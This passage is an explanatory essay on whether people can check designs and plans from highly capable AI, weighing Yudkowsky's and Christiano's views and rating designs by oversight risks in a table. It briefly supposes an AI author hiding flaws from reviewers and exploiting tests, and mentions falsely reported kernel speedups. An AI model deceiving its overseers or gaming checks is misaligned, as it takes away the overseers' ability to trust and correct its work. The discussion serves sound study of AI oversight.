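People disagree most about designs from an AI far more capable than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about such systems, argues that if one were powerful enough to be decisive, people could not check any of its plans. It could consider options nobody has thought of, and the effects of its plans would depend on parts of the world that people do not understand. He compares this to showing medieval people the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they would not know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure.

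Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies that in most fields, checking work is much easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. If research is similar, people could use AI systems to make progress on safety, and check the results, well before any system could produce a decisive plan.

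The medieval owners of an air conditioner could easily have checked it by turning it on. They would have felt the cold air without knowing any physics, just as surgeons saw that ether worked. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for plans that people cannot try safely on a small scale. Nobody can divide patients into groups, or test a sample, when the first trial is also the real use. With no trials, the formula for a run without failures gives an upper limit of 100 percent for the failure rate.

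Christiano's point holds very well for proofs that a computer can check, and fairly well for radio chips. It also fits the Sakana case, because outsiders discovered that the speeds were false without writing faster kernels themselves. But they did so after the company had announced its results, which would be too late for an irreversible plan. Checking is also harder when the author may be hiding something, because the author succeeds if the reviewer misses even one serious flaw.

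The TASTE results suggest that proposals in safety research are not easy to check. Finished experiments should be easier to judge because other people can repeat them, so Christiano is probably right about a good deal of useful work. That does not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim is about the most powerful plans. No AI has yet produced such a plan, so we have no direct evidence about whether people could check one.

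### Which designs the objections affect most

The objections apply very unevenly to different designs. The table gives a rough rating of how serious each problem is when overseers use the best checks available:

| Design | Exploiting the test | Slow faults in wide use | Liability without understanding | Shared reviewer errors | Reliance on the designer's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal filter in a phone | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
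| Medicine | Low | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Proof of a clearly stated theorem | Low | None | Low | Low | Low |
| Large program without a full specification | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Plan that people can carry out only once | High | High | High | High | High |

A medicine cannot recognise a trial or change its behaviour to pass it. A search for new drugs may exploit errors in the program that predicts their effects, but patients' results will usually expose this. As with any other drug, the main danger is harm that appears only after the trial ends. A mathematical proof stays valid, and independent checkers can examine every step, though people still have to read the statement it proves.

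A large program is harder to classify, because overseers can check some parts much better than others. A company can check a payroll program by comparing its payslips with the old ones. If it asks a model to run the whole payroll department, it has much less to check against, because some decisions have no single right answer and a bad one may go unnoticed for years.
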